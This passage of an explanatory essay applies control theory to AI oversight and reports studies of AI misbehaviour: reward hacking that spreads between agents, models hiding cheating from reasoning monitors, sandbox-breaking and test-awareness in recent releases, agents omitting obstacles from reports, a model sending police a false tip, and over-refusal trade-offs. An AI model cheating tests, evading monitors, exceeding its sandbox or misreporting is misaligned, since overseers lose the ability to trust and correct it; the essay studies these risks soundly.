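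The entropy of the error record is the entropy that remains when x₀ is known, plus the information that the record carries about x₀. The onlooker's argument gives a minimum for the first of these quantities, and the stability argument gives a minimum for the second. Together they yield

entropy rate of e ≥ entropy rate of d + sum of log₂|λ|.

To return to frequencies, the proof uses the fact that a Gaussian signal has the highest entropy rate of all signals with the same spectrum F(ω). That maximum is the average of log₂√(2πeF(ω)) over frequency. The error's entropy rate is at most this average with spectrum F_e, and a Gaussian disturbance's entropy rate equals the average with spectrum F_d. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the constants, so the error's entropy rate minus the disturbance's is at most the average of log₂ S.

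The proof requires only that the controller's corrections come too late to depend on the current disturbance, not that the controller choose them in a particular way. Iglesias and Zang conclude that Bode's original result follows from causality, not linearity.

### What the proof assumes

Martins and Dahleh allow almost any controller but require an LTI plant and a stationary Gaussian disturbance, meaning one whose statistics do not change over time. The error must also become stationary, because otherwise its spectrum does not exist. A learning controller can meet this condition if its learning settles down, but may not if it keeps changing. If the error does not become stationary, S(ω) is undefined, but the inequality between entropy rates still holds, and Martins and colleagues use it directly. *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* (2018) gives a continuous-time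 version that also uses information rates when the signals are not stationary.

The Gaussian assumption matters more in practice. Fang (2014) shows in *Three laws of feedback systems* that without it, the lower bound for a stable plant falls from zero to −J, where J is the disturbance's *negentropy rate*. This is the amount by which the disturbance's entropy rate falls short of that of a Gaussian signal with the same spectrum. If J is positive, the theorem no longer rules out reducing disturbances at every frequency.

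A learning controller could use this gap if, for example, each disturbance is twice the square of the previous disturbance, minus 1. Starting from 0.3, the sequence begins 0.3, −0.82, 0.34, −0.76. Over a long run its spectrum is typically flat, like that of white noise, so an LTI controller cannot predict it. A controller that has learned the rule can calculate the next disturbance and cancel it, which reduces S at all frequencies at once.

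Faults in AI systems are unlikely to be Gaussian. Many are rare and abrupt, and some may follow rules that nobody has spotted. A learning overseer could therefore do better than the waterbed bound allows if the faults have a pattern that doesn't show up in their spectrum.

A learning controller could not remove the unpredictable part of a disturbance. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, derive a floor for the size of the error itself, without assuming that the disturbance is Gaussian or stationary. When the disturbance is Gaussian, the root-mean-square error is at least the root-mean-square size of the disturbance's unpredictable part, multiplied by the magnitudes of all the unstable eigenvalues.

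For the plant x_{k+1} = 2x_k + e_k, with a disturbance of Gaussian noise that has typical size 1 and no pattern over time, the floor is 2. A simple LTI controller that pushes back with 1.5 times the current deviation reaches this floor, so a neural network could do no better by this measure. It might do better by other measures. Fang and Zhu point out that minimizing the mean-square error can leave a small chance of a very large error, which is a poor trade-off in a safety-critical system. They also show that even with a Gaussian disturbance, reaching the floor for any other measure in the family they study, such as the average absolute error, would require a nonlinear controller.

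### Plants that are not linear

An LTI plant is a poor model of an AI agent, so the assumption that the plant is LTI matters at least as much as the assumption about the controller. Martins and colleagues note that part of the result, the inequality without the λ terms, also holds for nonlinear loops that take at least one step to respond. In those loops, the average of log₂ S cannot be negative if the disturbance is Gaussian and the signals are stationary. Iglesias and Zang prove that the two entropy rates are equal when the open loop is stable and the influence of old inputs fades.

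Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, give an error floor for any causal plant and any causal controller. The floor depends only on how unpredictable each disturbance is, given the earlier ones. They explicitly include deep learning and reinforcement learning. The floor holds for every function a neural network might approximate, even though a large enough network can approximate almost any function.

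The instability term is harder to generalize because a nonlinear plant has no fixed eigenvalues. Yüksel (2018), in *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels*, replaces the sum of log₂|λ| with a long-run average of log₂|J|, where J is the determinant of the Jacobian matrix and |J| is the factor by which one step expands a small cluster of neighbouring states. The controller must receive information about the plant at least at this average rate. For a linear plant whose eigenvalues are all unstable, with Gaussian noise and a time-invariant controller, the result reduces to Bode's integral. The proof assumes that the plant's steps are invertible and that the correction is added to the plant's own motion.

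The average in Yüksel's theorem is taken over the states the plant visits, which depend partly on the controller. A driver cannot change how fast a skid grows on ice, but can take a gritted road instead. Similarly, an overseer may be able to keep an AI agent to tasks in which small mistakes do not grow, which would reduce the lower bound.

These theorems still apply to AI oversight only if the disturbance comes from outside the loop and the correction adds to it numerically. Incident counts nearly meet both conditions. If the company that adjusts its safeguards every Friday replaced its fixed rule with a neural network, the network could learn that busy and quiet weeks alternate and tighten the safeguards before the busy ones. But if the weekly excess were patternless Gaussian noise, the network could not reduce it, and the best policy would be to leave the safeguards alone.

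When an agent deletes files it should have kept, the fault is the plant's own response rather than an outside disturbance, and blocking the deletion does not add a number to that response. Much of what overseers want to correct is like this. Late corrections still cannot cancel surprises, but in these cases the theorems no longer give a lower bound on the remaining harm.

### Advance warning

A controller that learns about a disturbance before it arrives is not subject to the same floor. Martins and colleagues study a disturbance that takes time to reach the plant while a separate channel carries news of it to the controller. They compare this with an animal that sees or hears something before it makes contact. If the channel can carry C bits per step, the floor falls by C:

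average of log₂ S ≥ sum of log₂|λ| − C.

For a stable plant, one bit of advance information about the disturbance per step would allow the loop to halve a Gaussian disturbance at every frequency. Martins and colleagues construct a case with a Gaussian channel in which a loop attains the bound. With unlimited channel capacity, the controller could cancel the disturbance completely.

The bound does not depend on how early the warning comes, so a warning at very short notice may help less than the formula suggests. Martins and colleagues describe adding timing to the bound as a difficult open problem.

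An overseer of an AI agent gets advance information by reading the agent's plan before it acts, or by testing a model before release. The capacity C includes only information about the coming disturbance. A long plan that leaves out the harmful step adds little to C, even if the overseer reads it carefully.

### What a waterbed law for training would need

The claim about training is that making one fault rarer makes others more common. To make this a conservation law, someone would have to name the quantity that stays fixed. In Bode's theorem, that quantity is the integral of log |S| over frequency. Frequency works because every steady cycle has exactly one place on the scale, and the integral gives frequency bands of equal width equal weight.

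Faults in a model have no such scale, so any total across them would depend on how they were listed. Suppose one listed a thousand faults, took the logarithm of the ratio of each fault's rate after training to its rate before, and added up the results. Splitting "dishonesty" into ten kinds of lie would give it up to ten times the weight in that sum.

A proof would also need a constraint like causality in feedback control, where a controller must set its correction before it can measure the disturbance that the correction will meet. But a trained model receives the request before it answers, and its developers can test, retrain and retest it before release.

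Training also changes the plant, and Bode's integral fixes total log sensitivity only for a given plant. The integral would not have prevented the X-29's designers from making the aircraft stable by moving its centre of gravity forward, though that would have made it somewhat less efficient. Nobody appears to have proved a conservation law for training.

The claim could still be true as an empirical regularity. A fair test would fix the list of faults and their weights in advance, train many versions of one model with different penalties, and check whether the weighted total stayed the same or at least never fell below some level. A trade-off is much weaker evidence, since it requires only that one fault fell while another rose.

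### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

The best-documented trade-off of this kind is between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested many language models on prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as questions about preventing a crime. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

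Simple statistics can produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Centre of harmful scores | Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
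| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

Moving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 lowers one error rate and raises the other, but neither the sum of the two rates nor the sum of their logarithms stays fixed. If better training moves the harmful scores to 3, both error rates fall.

Still, if a nurse and a poisoner type the same question about a fatal dose, no scoring method can tell them apart from the words alone. This limit comes from the information in the request, so a model that knows more about the situation can do better.

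Developers have improved this trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block requests for help with weapons, such as chemical weapons. An early version refused too many harmless requests. In automated tests, a later version cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent, and it raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

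A conservation law cannot fail a test if its defenders can choose the conserved quantity afterwards. Almost any improvement requires more of something, so a defender of the waterbed picture might say here that the trouble had moved into the extra computation.

Earlier training had taught OpenAI's models either to comply fully or to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety rules. They report that the models became more helpful and safer, with safety improving most on requests that could serve good or bad ends.

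### Faults that rise and fall together

Adding one fault to a model can make others more common, whereas a strict conservation law for faults would make them rarer. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025, *Emergent Misalignment*) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of selected questions about other subjects around 20 per cent of the time. For instance, it praised the idea of AI ruling over humans and gave dangerous advice. The original model did not give such answers to these questions.

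In a control experiment, the code was equally insecure, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples did not show the wider change, so the insecure code was not enough by itself to cause it, and the apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered.

Further training can also reverse the damage across the board. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) traced much of the effect to a pattern inside the model that they associate with a "toxic persona". Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

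Many faults rose together and then fell together in these experiments, which is evidence against a fixed total of faults but does not rule out a minimum. A bad controller can likewise raise Bode's total above its minimum, and a better one can bring it back down. Refuting a minimum would require showing that a well-trained model improves on every fault in a list fixed beforehand. The experiments do show that some faults share a cause, and correcting it reduces several at once.

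Training can also make a fault harder to see without making it rarer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on its tasks. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating, but its written reasoning showed less sign of it. An observer who counted only visible faults would have recorded an improvement. The cheating was the same fault made harder to detect, so this is not a case of one fault replacing another.

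### Two model releases from November 2026

OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra look more like a waterbed effect. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

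The two changes might be connected. Training that discourages improper ways around an obstacle could leave a model stuck more often, giving it more obstacles to report and more chances to leave one out. The published comparison cannot show whether this happened, because many things change between two releases. Even unrelated faults would sometimes move in opposite directions by chance. If a company ran twenty unrelated tests and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, some scores would almost always rise while others fell.

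OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. If a conservation law applied, some other fault should have grown as a result, and a defender of the law would have to say which fault grew and by how much.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released the same month, shows a much larger change. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) gives Anthropic's results from a sandbox, a closed test environment, that the company had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

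In waterbed terms, the fall in boundary violations was traded for a rise in suspicion. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is about 3.7 on the base-2 logarithmic scale used above, but nobody can say how much extra suspicion would balance it, or whether suspicion counts as a fault at all. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that the trade-off may not be necessary. It crossed the boundary almost as rarely, in 3.3 per cent of scenarios, and if it was among the recent models in Anthropic's comparison, it also voiced less suspicion.

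More worryingly, a model may behave better because it suspects a test, and the 3.1 per cent would then understate how often it crosses boundaries in real use. That would be a measurement error, which a conservation law could neither explain nor correct. Anthropic says that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

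## Delay and limited power to correct

Bode's integral has the same value whether a stable loop responds in a second or a week, but the minimum height of the loop's peaks grows exponentially with the delay.

A second limit is how strongly the controller can correct. A deviation that grows during the delay can become too large for even the strongest possible correction to counter.

### The price of a late correction

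The minimum height comes from the *complementary sensitivity function*, T = 1 − S. Since S = 1/(1 + L), T = L/(1 + L). Sensor errors reach the output multiplied by the size of T. T also determines how accurate the designer's model has to be. If T peaks at 8, a relative error of one eighth in L at that frequency can make the loop unstable.

At an unstable pole p, L is infinite, so S(p) = 0 and T(p) = 1, as Johansson explains in *Limitations and Conflicts*, a set of lecture slides from KTH in Stockholm. This point lies in the right half of the complex plane, while steady cycles lie on the imaginary axis. By the *maximum modulus principle*, a function that is smooth and bounded throughout the right half-plane is never larger there than its largest size on the imaginary axis. The size of T must therefore reach at least 1 at some frequency, which is a weak restriction until one adds a delay.

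Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), from the control department at Lund University, represents a delay of τ as a factor exp(−sτ) in L. For a steady cycle this factor has size 1, so it changes only the timing of the correction. At s = p it equals exp(−pτ), which is less than 1. Now define

M(s) = exp(sτ) × T(s) = L₀/(1 + L),

where L₀ is the loop without its delay. If the closed loop is stable and L₀ dies away at high frequencies, M is smooth and bounded in the right half-plane. On the imaginary axis M and T have the same size. At the pole, M(p) = exp(pτ) × 1. The maximum modulus principle then gives

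peak of |T(iω)| ≥ exp(pτ).

S and T add up to 1, so the peak of |S| is at least exp(pτ) − 1 for every stabilizing LTI controller.

The factor exp(pτ) is 2 raised to the number of doubling times in the delay.

| Delay, in doubling times | Smallest possible peak of T | Error in the model that can destabilize the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 71% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.8% |

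Johansson applies the same ideas to a one-metre rod balanced on a hand of equal mass. The unstable pole is about 4.5 per second, higher than Stein's 3.1 because the rod also moves the hand. Johansson says balancing the rod requires a response within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The peak of T is at least 1.6 with a 0.1-second delay and 2.5 with a 0.2-second delay.

The slides also give two rules of thumb for a reasonably robust loop. Its bandwidth should be at least 2p, to keep up with the instability, and at most 1/τ, because of the delay. A loop can meet both only if τ is no more than 1/(2p), which is about 0.72 of a doubling time. By that standard, if a fault doubles daily, an overseer has about 17 hours to detect it, decide what to do and make the correction work.

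### Simple and predictive correction

Some loops can tolerate longer delays than the rule of thumb allows. How much longer depends on what the controller knows. Take the simplest unstable process, in which a deviation x grows at the rate px and the controller subtracts a correction u:

x′ = px − u.

Suppose the controller makes u proportional to the latest deviation it knows about, which is τ old, so that u(t) = k × x(t − τ). If x changes slowly, x(t − τ) is roughly x − τx′. Substituting this gives

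(1 − kτ)x′ = (p − k)x.

The deviation shrinks only if k is greater than p, because otherwise the correction is weaker than the growth. In this approximation k must also be below 1/τ, or the late corrections will overshoot. Both conditions can be met only if pτ is below 1.

The exact calculation gives the same threshold. At the edge of stability, x is a steady cycle of some frequency ω. Inserting that cycle into the equation gives k cos(ωτ) = p and k sin(ωτ) = ω, and therefore

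tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(pτ).

For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the left side is greater than 1, so a solution exists only if pτ is below 1. The controller has little room for error well before pτ reaches 1. The strength k must lie between p and about 2.5p when pτ is 0.5, and between p and 1.17p when pτ is 0.9.

The condition pτ < 1 means the delay must be less than 1.44 doubling times, or about 35 hours for a fault that doubles daily. A committee that met weekly and corrected such a fault in proportion to last week's count would fail no matter how strong a correction it chose.

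A controller with more information can stabilize the process at any delay. Suppose it has the exact value of p and a record of the corrections it has already sent. To predict what x will be when a new correction arrives, it can multiply the current deviation by exp(pτ) and subtract the effect of the corrections still on their way. If it makes each new correction proportional to that prediction, the deviation fades as it would in a loop with no delay.

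The prediction error still grows exponentially with the delay, however. If the delay is a week and the deviation doubles daily, miscounting by one unit today makes the prediction wrong by 128 units. An error in p is just as serious. If the true doubling time is 22 hours instead of 24, the deviation grows 199-fold over the week instead of 128-fold. Delay therefore makes control fragile long before it makes control impossible. An overseer of an AI system may know only roughly how fast a fault is spreading, and so is likely to run into trouble while control is still possible but fragile.

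### The point of no return

The predictive controller can also require corrections larger than anyone can supply. Suppose the correction can never exceed U. Without correction, a deviation x grows at the rate px, so a correction can shrink it only while px is less than U, or x is less than U/p. Above that size, the deviation keeps growing even with the largest possible correction.

If a deviation has size x when the delay begins, it has size x × exp(pτ) when the first correction takes effect. It is recoverable only if

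x × exp(pτ) < U/p.

For example, suppose compromised accounts on a network double every day because attackers use each one to break into another, and staff can restore 100 accounts a day. Then p is ln 2, or 0.693 per day, and U/p is about 144 accounts.

| Delay | Largest recoverable number, restoring 100 a day | Restoring 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 289 |
| One day | 72 | 144 |
| Three days | 18 | 36 |
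| One week | 1.1 | 2.3 |

If staff start work one day after 70 accounts are compromised, they will face 140. These produce about 97 more a day, and the staff restore 100, so the total falls very slowly at first and takes about five days to clear. If there had been 80 accounts, the total would have reached 160 after the same delay, and the staff would never have caught up.

The second column shows that extra authority helps little, because doubling the staff allows only one more day of delay. If ten accounts are compromised and the staff respond a week later, they would have to be able to restore nearly 900 accounts a day to recover.

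A limit on how quickly the correction can increase has a similar effect. Suppose the staff start with no capacity and each day add enough people to restore ten more accounts a day. If capacity rises at a steady rate R, solving the same equation shows that they can recover only from a deviation below R/p², which is about 21 accounts here, even though their capacity has no upper limit.

These results need weaker assumptions than the bound on T. They hold even if the plant and the controller are nonlinear and the controller predicts perfectly. They require only that the deviation grows at least as fast as px and that no correction exceeds U. The growth must continue, however. If the network has only 120 accounts, the attack runs out of new accounts before it reaches 144, and the staff can eventually restore them all.

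The form of the correction matters too. Restoring accounts one at a time subtracts from x, while fixing the weakness that lets one compromised account break into another reduces p. If the fix makes p negative, the point of no return disappears.

### The Gripen

Stein notes that a controller with bounded authority can make an unstable plant only *locally stable*, meaning that it can bring the plant back from small deviations but not from large ones. This applies to limits on the speed of a correction as well as on its size.

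Stein illustrated the speed limit with a simulation of a controller for the X-29, an unstable research aircraft, in which the control surfaces had a maximum speed. The simulated aircraft responded normally to small commands, apart from overshooting by about 100 per cent. With larger commands the surfaces reached their maximum speed, and a very small further increase in the command then made the aircraft diverge.

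A surface moving at its maximum speed may still be catching up with an old command when the controller reverses it. The correction arrives late, and the extra delay grows with the size of the movement. For instance, a surface that can move at 60 degrees per second can follow swings of 10 degrees at up to 6 rad/s, but swings of 20 degrees only at up to 3 rad/s. Stein describes this as a loss of available bandwidth for large signals, which a designer who tests only small movements will not see.

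The JAS-39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, was about half as unstable as the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing on 2 February 1989, during one of its first test flights, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. According to the press reports that Stein cites, the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces were already moving as fast as they could, and the control hardware had not malfunctioned.

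Saab redesigned the control laws. Stein explains that a designer can reduce the danger by assuming a lower available bandwidth from the start, but that Bode's integral then makes the aircraft more sensitive to disturbances. A second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. The next redesign worked, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996.

### Chernobyl

Stein's other example is the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. At low power, the reactor had an unstable pole because more steam in its cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. At the normal output of 3,200 megawatts of heat, other effects outweighed this one, so the reactor was stable. The operating rules therefore forbade running it for long below 700 megawatts.

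On the night of the accident, the operators were preparing an electrical test. While changing to a different set of detectors, they neglected to switch on the automatic power control, and the reactor's output fell to 30 megawatts. They brought it back to 200 megawatts by withdrawing control rods, which slow the reaction when inserted. Later they withdrew more, until only six to eight rods remained in the core, although the rules required at least 30. The operators also disabled two sets of circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically.

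When the test began, steam started to build up. The power controller inserted all three available banks of rods at full speed. Stein describes this response as "too little control authority, applied too slowly". The output rose to an estimated 300,000 megawatts, about a hundred times the reactor's rating.

From the final rise in power, Stein estimates that Chernobyl's unstable pole was between 1.5 and 2 per second, so the output doubled in about 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. A ten-foot stick has the same instability and is much easier to balance than a short one. The X-29's pole was three or four times as large, but the aircraft completed its flight tests safely because its control surfaces were fast and strong enough to correct the instability. Chernobyl's control rods were not fast and strong enough to correct the reactor's.

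Stein also blames the designers for relying on a written rule against running at low power instead of hardware that enforced it. He thinks the automatic shutdown could still have saved the reactor late in the sequence if the operators had not been able to disable it. Stein's account draws on a 1986 seminar by Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory. An international review in 1992 put more of the blame on the reactor's design, including control rods whose graphite sections could briefly strengthen the reaction as the rods went in. If so, the correction was too slow and also, at first, partly in the wrong direction.

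An emergency stop for an AI system could fail in the same ways. Staff might disable the stop to finish a test, or it might work too slowly once a fault has spread. U in the formula therefore has to be the correction available when the stop is needed, not the correction described in the safety plan.

### Which AI failures compound

The exponential formulas apply only to failures in which existing harm produces more harm, and many AI failures do not grow this way. If an agent deletes a hundred files an hour, a week's delay in stopping it means seven times as many deleted files as a day's delay. The damage can be severe, and some of it may be permanent, but it grows linearly and p is zero.

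Copies of an agent can affect either x or p. If a company runs ten thousand copies of a model with the same fault, the fault starts out large but grows only if the company adds copies. If a faulty agent starts another agent with the same instructions every hour, and each new agent does the same, there will be 1,024 agents after ten hours. The growth continues until they run out of computing power or someone revokes their access.

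Errors can also spread within a single task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. The first error occurred at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 74 of the runs, the agents reused the resulting mistake, such as a false belief or a bad plan, in later steps.

An error that is reused does not necessarily grow exponentially. Wang and colleagues describe a case from another team's work in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for some information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The error lasted for the rest of the run but did not multiply. In the 95 runs, an error typically passed through about five recorded steps before the failure became visible, and the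 study did not measure whether it grew at each step.

The study does provide evidence about authority. An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the agents made some response in 34. None of those responses fully removed the original mistake. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, and later went wrong in a similar way. Faster detection would not have helped much, because the agents did not correct the source of the error. Anthropic's Claude made these classifications by following a written protocol, and the researchers have not yet compared its judgements with human readers' across the whole protocol. In the 88 runs where they could compare its choice of first error with the decisive mistake people had identified, the two were within one step of each other 59 per cent of the time.

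Cheating that agents learn from one another is a better candidate for an unstable pole. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so they could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating. Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted.

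Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. Every network contained one agent set up to cheat and 64 that submitted honest code. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

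At that rate, cheating doubles about every two rounds. If the growth were truly exponential, simple proportional correction would have to take effect within about three rounds. But there are several reasons not to treat this rate as a fixed p:

- Some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, although they had seen no cheat, so part of the growth may have had another cause.
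- On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.
- The model matters. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.
- The share of agents who cheat cannot exceed 100 per cent, so exponential growth has to stop.

An overseer can also lower the growth rate. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12 per cent of the others were cheating after three rounds. Starting afresh also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

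In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats before other agents saw them, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Although the reviewer was fast and accurate, it could only label the cheats, which stayed in the record.

Warnings also worked less well once a cheat had official approval. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, and 82 per cent did if it was marked as accepted. Vaid infers that a warning should arrive before the system accepts the work. The experiment varied the label but not the timing, so it does not measure the effect of each extra round of delay. It does suggest that an automatic check can weaken a late correction by approving the fault in the meantime.

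### How long detection takes

A 2026 incident provides an example of delay outside an experiment. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, which CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates to 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

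Detection seems to have taken most of that time. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what the model had done.

The delay did little harm in this case. A false tip does not produce more false tips, so p was zero. The police also found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, so the police website's handling of tips had already contained the error.

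The same 81-day delay would be disastrous for a fault that compounds, since one that doubled every week would grow about 3,000-fold in that time. With this delay, simple proportional correction could control only faults that take longer than 56 days to double. The full delay in Anthropic's retraining loop was even longer. Fortune reported that Anthropic was still changing its training in October to make such behaviour less likely.

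One incident cannot show how quickly AI companies usually detect faults. This one also happened while a model was practising tasks on public websites, so it is weak evidence of how fast a live monitor can halt an agent at work. If a person takes an hour to act on a monitor's alert, the total delay is about an hour, even if the monitor raised the alert within two seconds.

### METR's doubling time

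METR, an organization that tests AI models, publishes the growth rate of models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it can complete with a given reliability, such as 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. This growth rate is easy to mistake for an unstable pole.

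The trend is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons of individual models were less certain.

The 3.6-month doubling time cannot be used to calculate how much delay overseers can allow. Putting it into the formula gives p = 0.19 per month, and the condition pτ < 1 then gives a limit of 5.2 months, but an unstable pole describes how a deviation grows within one plant when nobody corrects it. METR's chart plots the horizons of different models against their release dates, so the doubling time does not describe how any single model changes when its overseers are slow.

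A model's time horizon measures its ability rather than its deviation from what overseers want. A model that can complete an eight-hour task may be more dangerous than one that can manage only an hour, but it may also follow instructions better. We therefore can't infer how fast any fault is growing from the growth rate of the time horizon.

The growth also comes largely from outside the oversight loop, as developers build new models. Installing a more powerful furnace every winter does not make a house's temperature unstable, though the thermostat may need adjusting each time. Similarly, longer horizons can change the numbers in the formulas, although horizon length is not itself one of them. Agents that work alone for longer may do more between reviews, and a new model may spread errors at a different rate. An overseer who measured p and U for last year's model should measure them again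 for the new one.

AI research is a possible exception, since better models can help to build still better ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this was already happening at one company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, AI systems will be able to replace a company's entire human research staff.

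If capability feeds its own growth in this way, an unstable pole could describe the process. The plant would then be a company's research programme rather than a deployed agent, and the overseers would be its managers or a government. Their delay would include the time they need to notice the acceleration, agree that it is dangerous and slow the research.

Estimating p for that loop would require knowing how much each gain in capability speeds up the next, which cannot be inferred from a twofold speed-up at one moment. If AI assistance held the speed at twice the old rate, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. But if each gain raised the speed further, the doubling time could shrink, and no fixed p would describe the growth. Outsiders have little evidence for an estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could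 help other developers move faster.

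## What an overseer must be able to observe

A controller fails if the deviation it should correct never shows up in its measurements, even if it has no delay and unlimited authority. For linear systems with known rules, control theory has an exact test of whether the measurements are sufficient. Developers of AI models face an unusual version of this problem because they can measure everything inside a model and still not know what the measurements mean.

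### Kalman's rank test

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with later inputs, determines how it will behave. For a stick balanced on a fingertip, the state includes the angle of the lean and how fast the angle is changing. A system is *observable* if someone can work out its state from its inputs and outputs recorded over a period of time.

Rudolf Kalman, an engineer and mathematician, introduced this idea around 1960. A linear time-invariant system with n state variables has the form

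x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

where x is the state, u is the correction and y is the sensor reading. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the correction enters, and C which combination of state variables the sensor reads.

An observer who knows u can subtract its effect, so suppose u is zero. The reading is then y = Cx. Differentiating it once gives y′ = CAx, and differentiating again gives y″ = CA²x. After the first n equations, further derivatives add no information, because Aⁿ is a linear combination of lower powers of A by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem. The observer can therefore determine the state if and only if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, which means that it has n linearly independent rows.

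Take a system with two state variables. One decays and the other grows:

x1′ = −x1

x2′ = 0.1 × x2

If the sensor reads only x1, then C = (1, 0) and CA = (−1, 0). The second row is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1 and the system is unobservable.

No controller that relies on this sensor can stabilize the system. Suppose the system runs twice from the same x1, with x2 starting at 0 in one run and at 1 in the other. The sensor gives identical readings in both runs, so the controller sends identical corrections, whatever rule it follows. These shift both values of x2 equally, so the gap between them still grows as exp(0.1t). After 70 units of time the gap is about 1,100, so x2 must be far from zero in at least one of the runs. The argument assumes that corrections add to the state, so it doesn't cover a restart that sets x2 to zero whatever its value, which would need no sensor.

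Now let the sensor read x1 + x2. Then C = (1, 1) and CA = (−1, 0.1), which are independent, so the system is observable. Adding the equations for y and y′ gives

x2 = (y + y′)/1.1.

If the sensor's reading, x1 + x2, is 5 and is falling at 2.8 per unit of time, x2 must be 2 and x1 must be 3. One sensor can separate the two variables here because they change at different rates. If both grew at 0.1, an overseer could never work out from the sum how much of it was x2.

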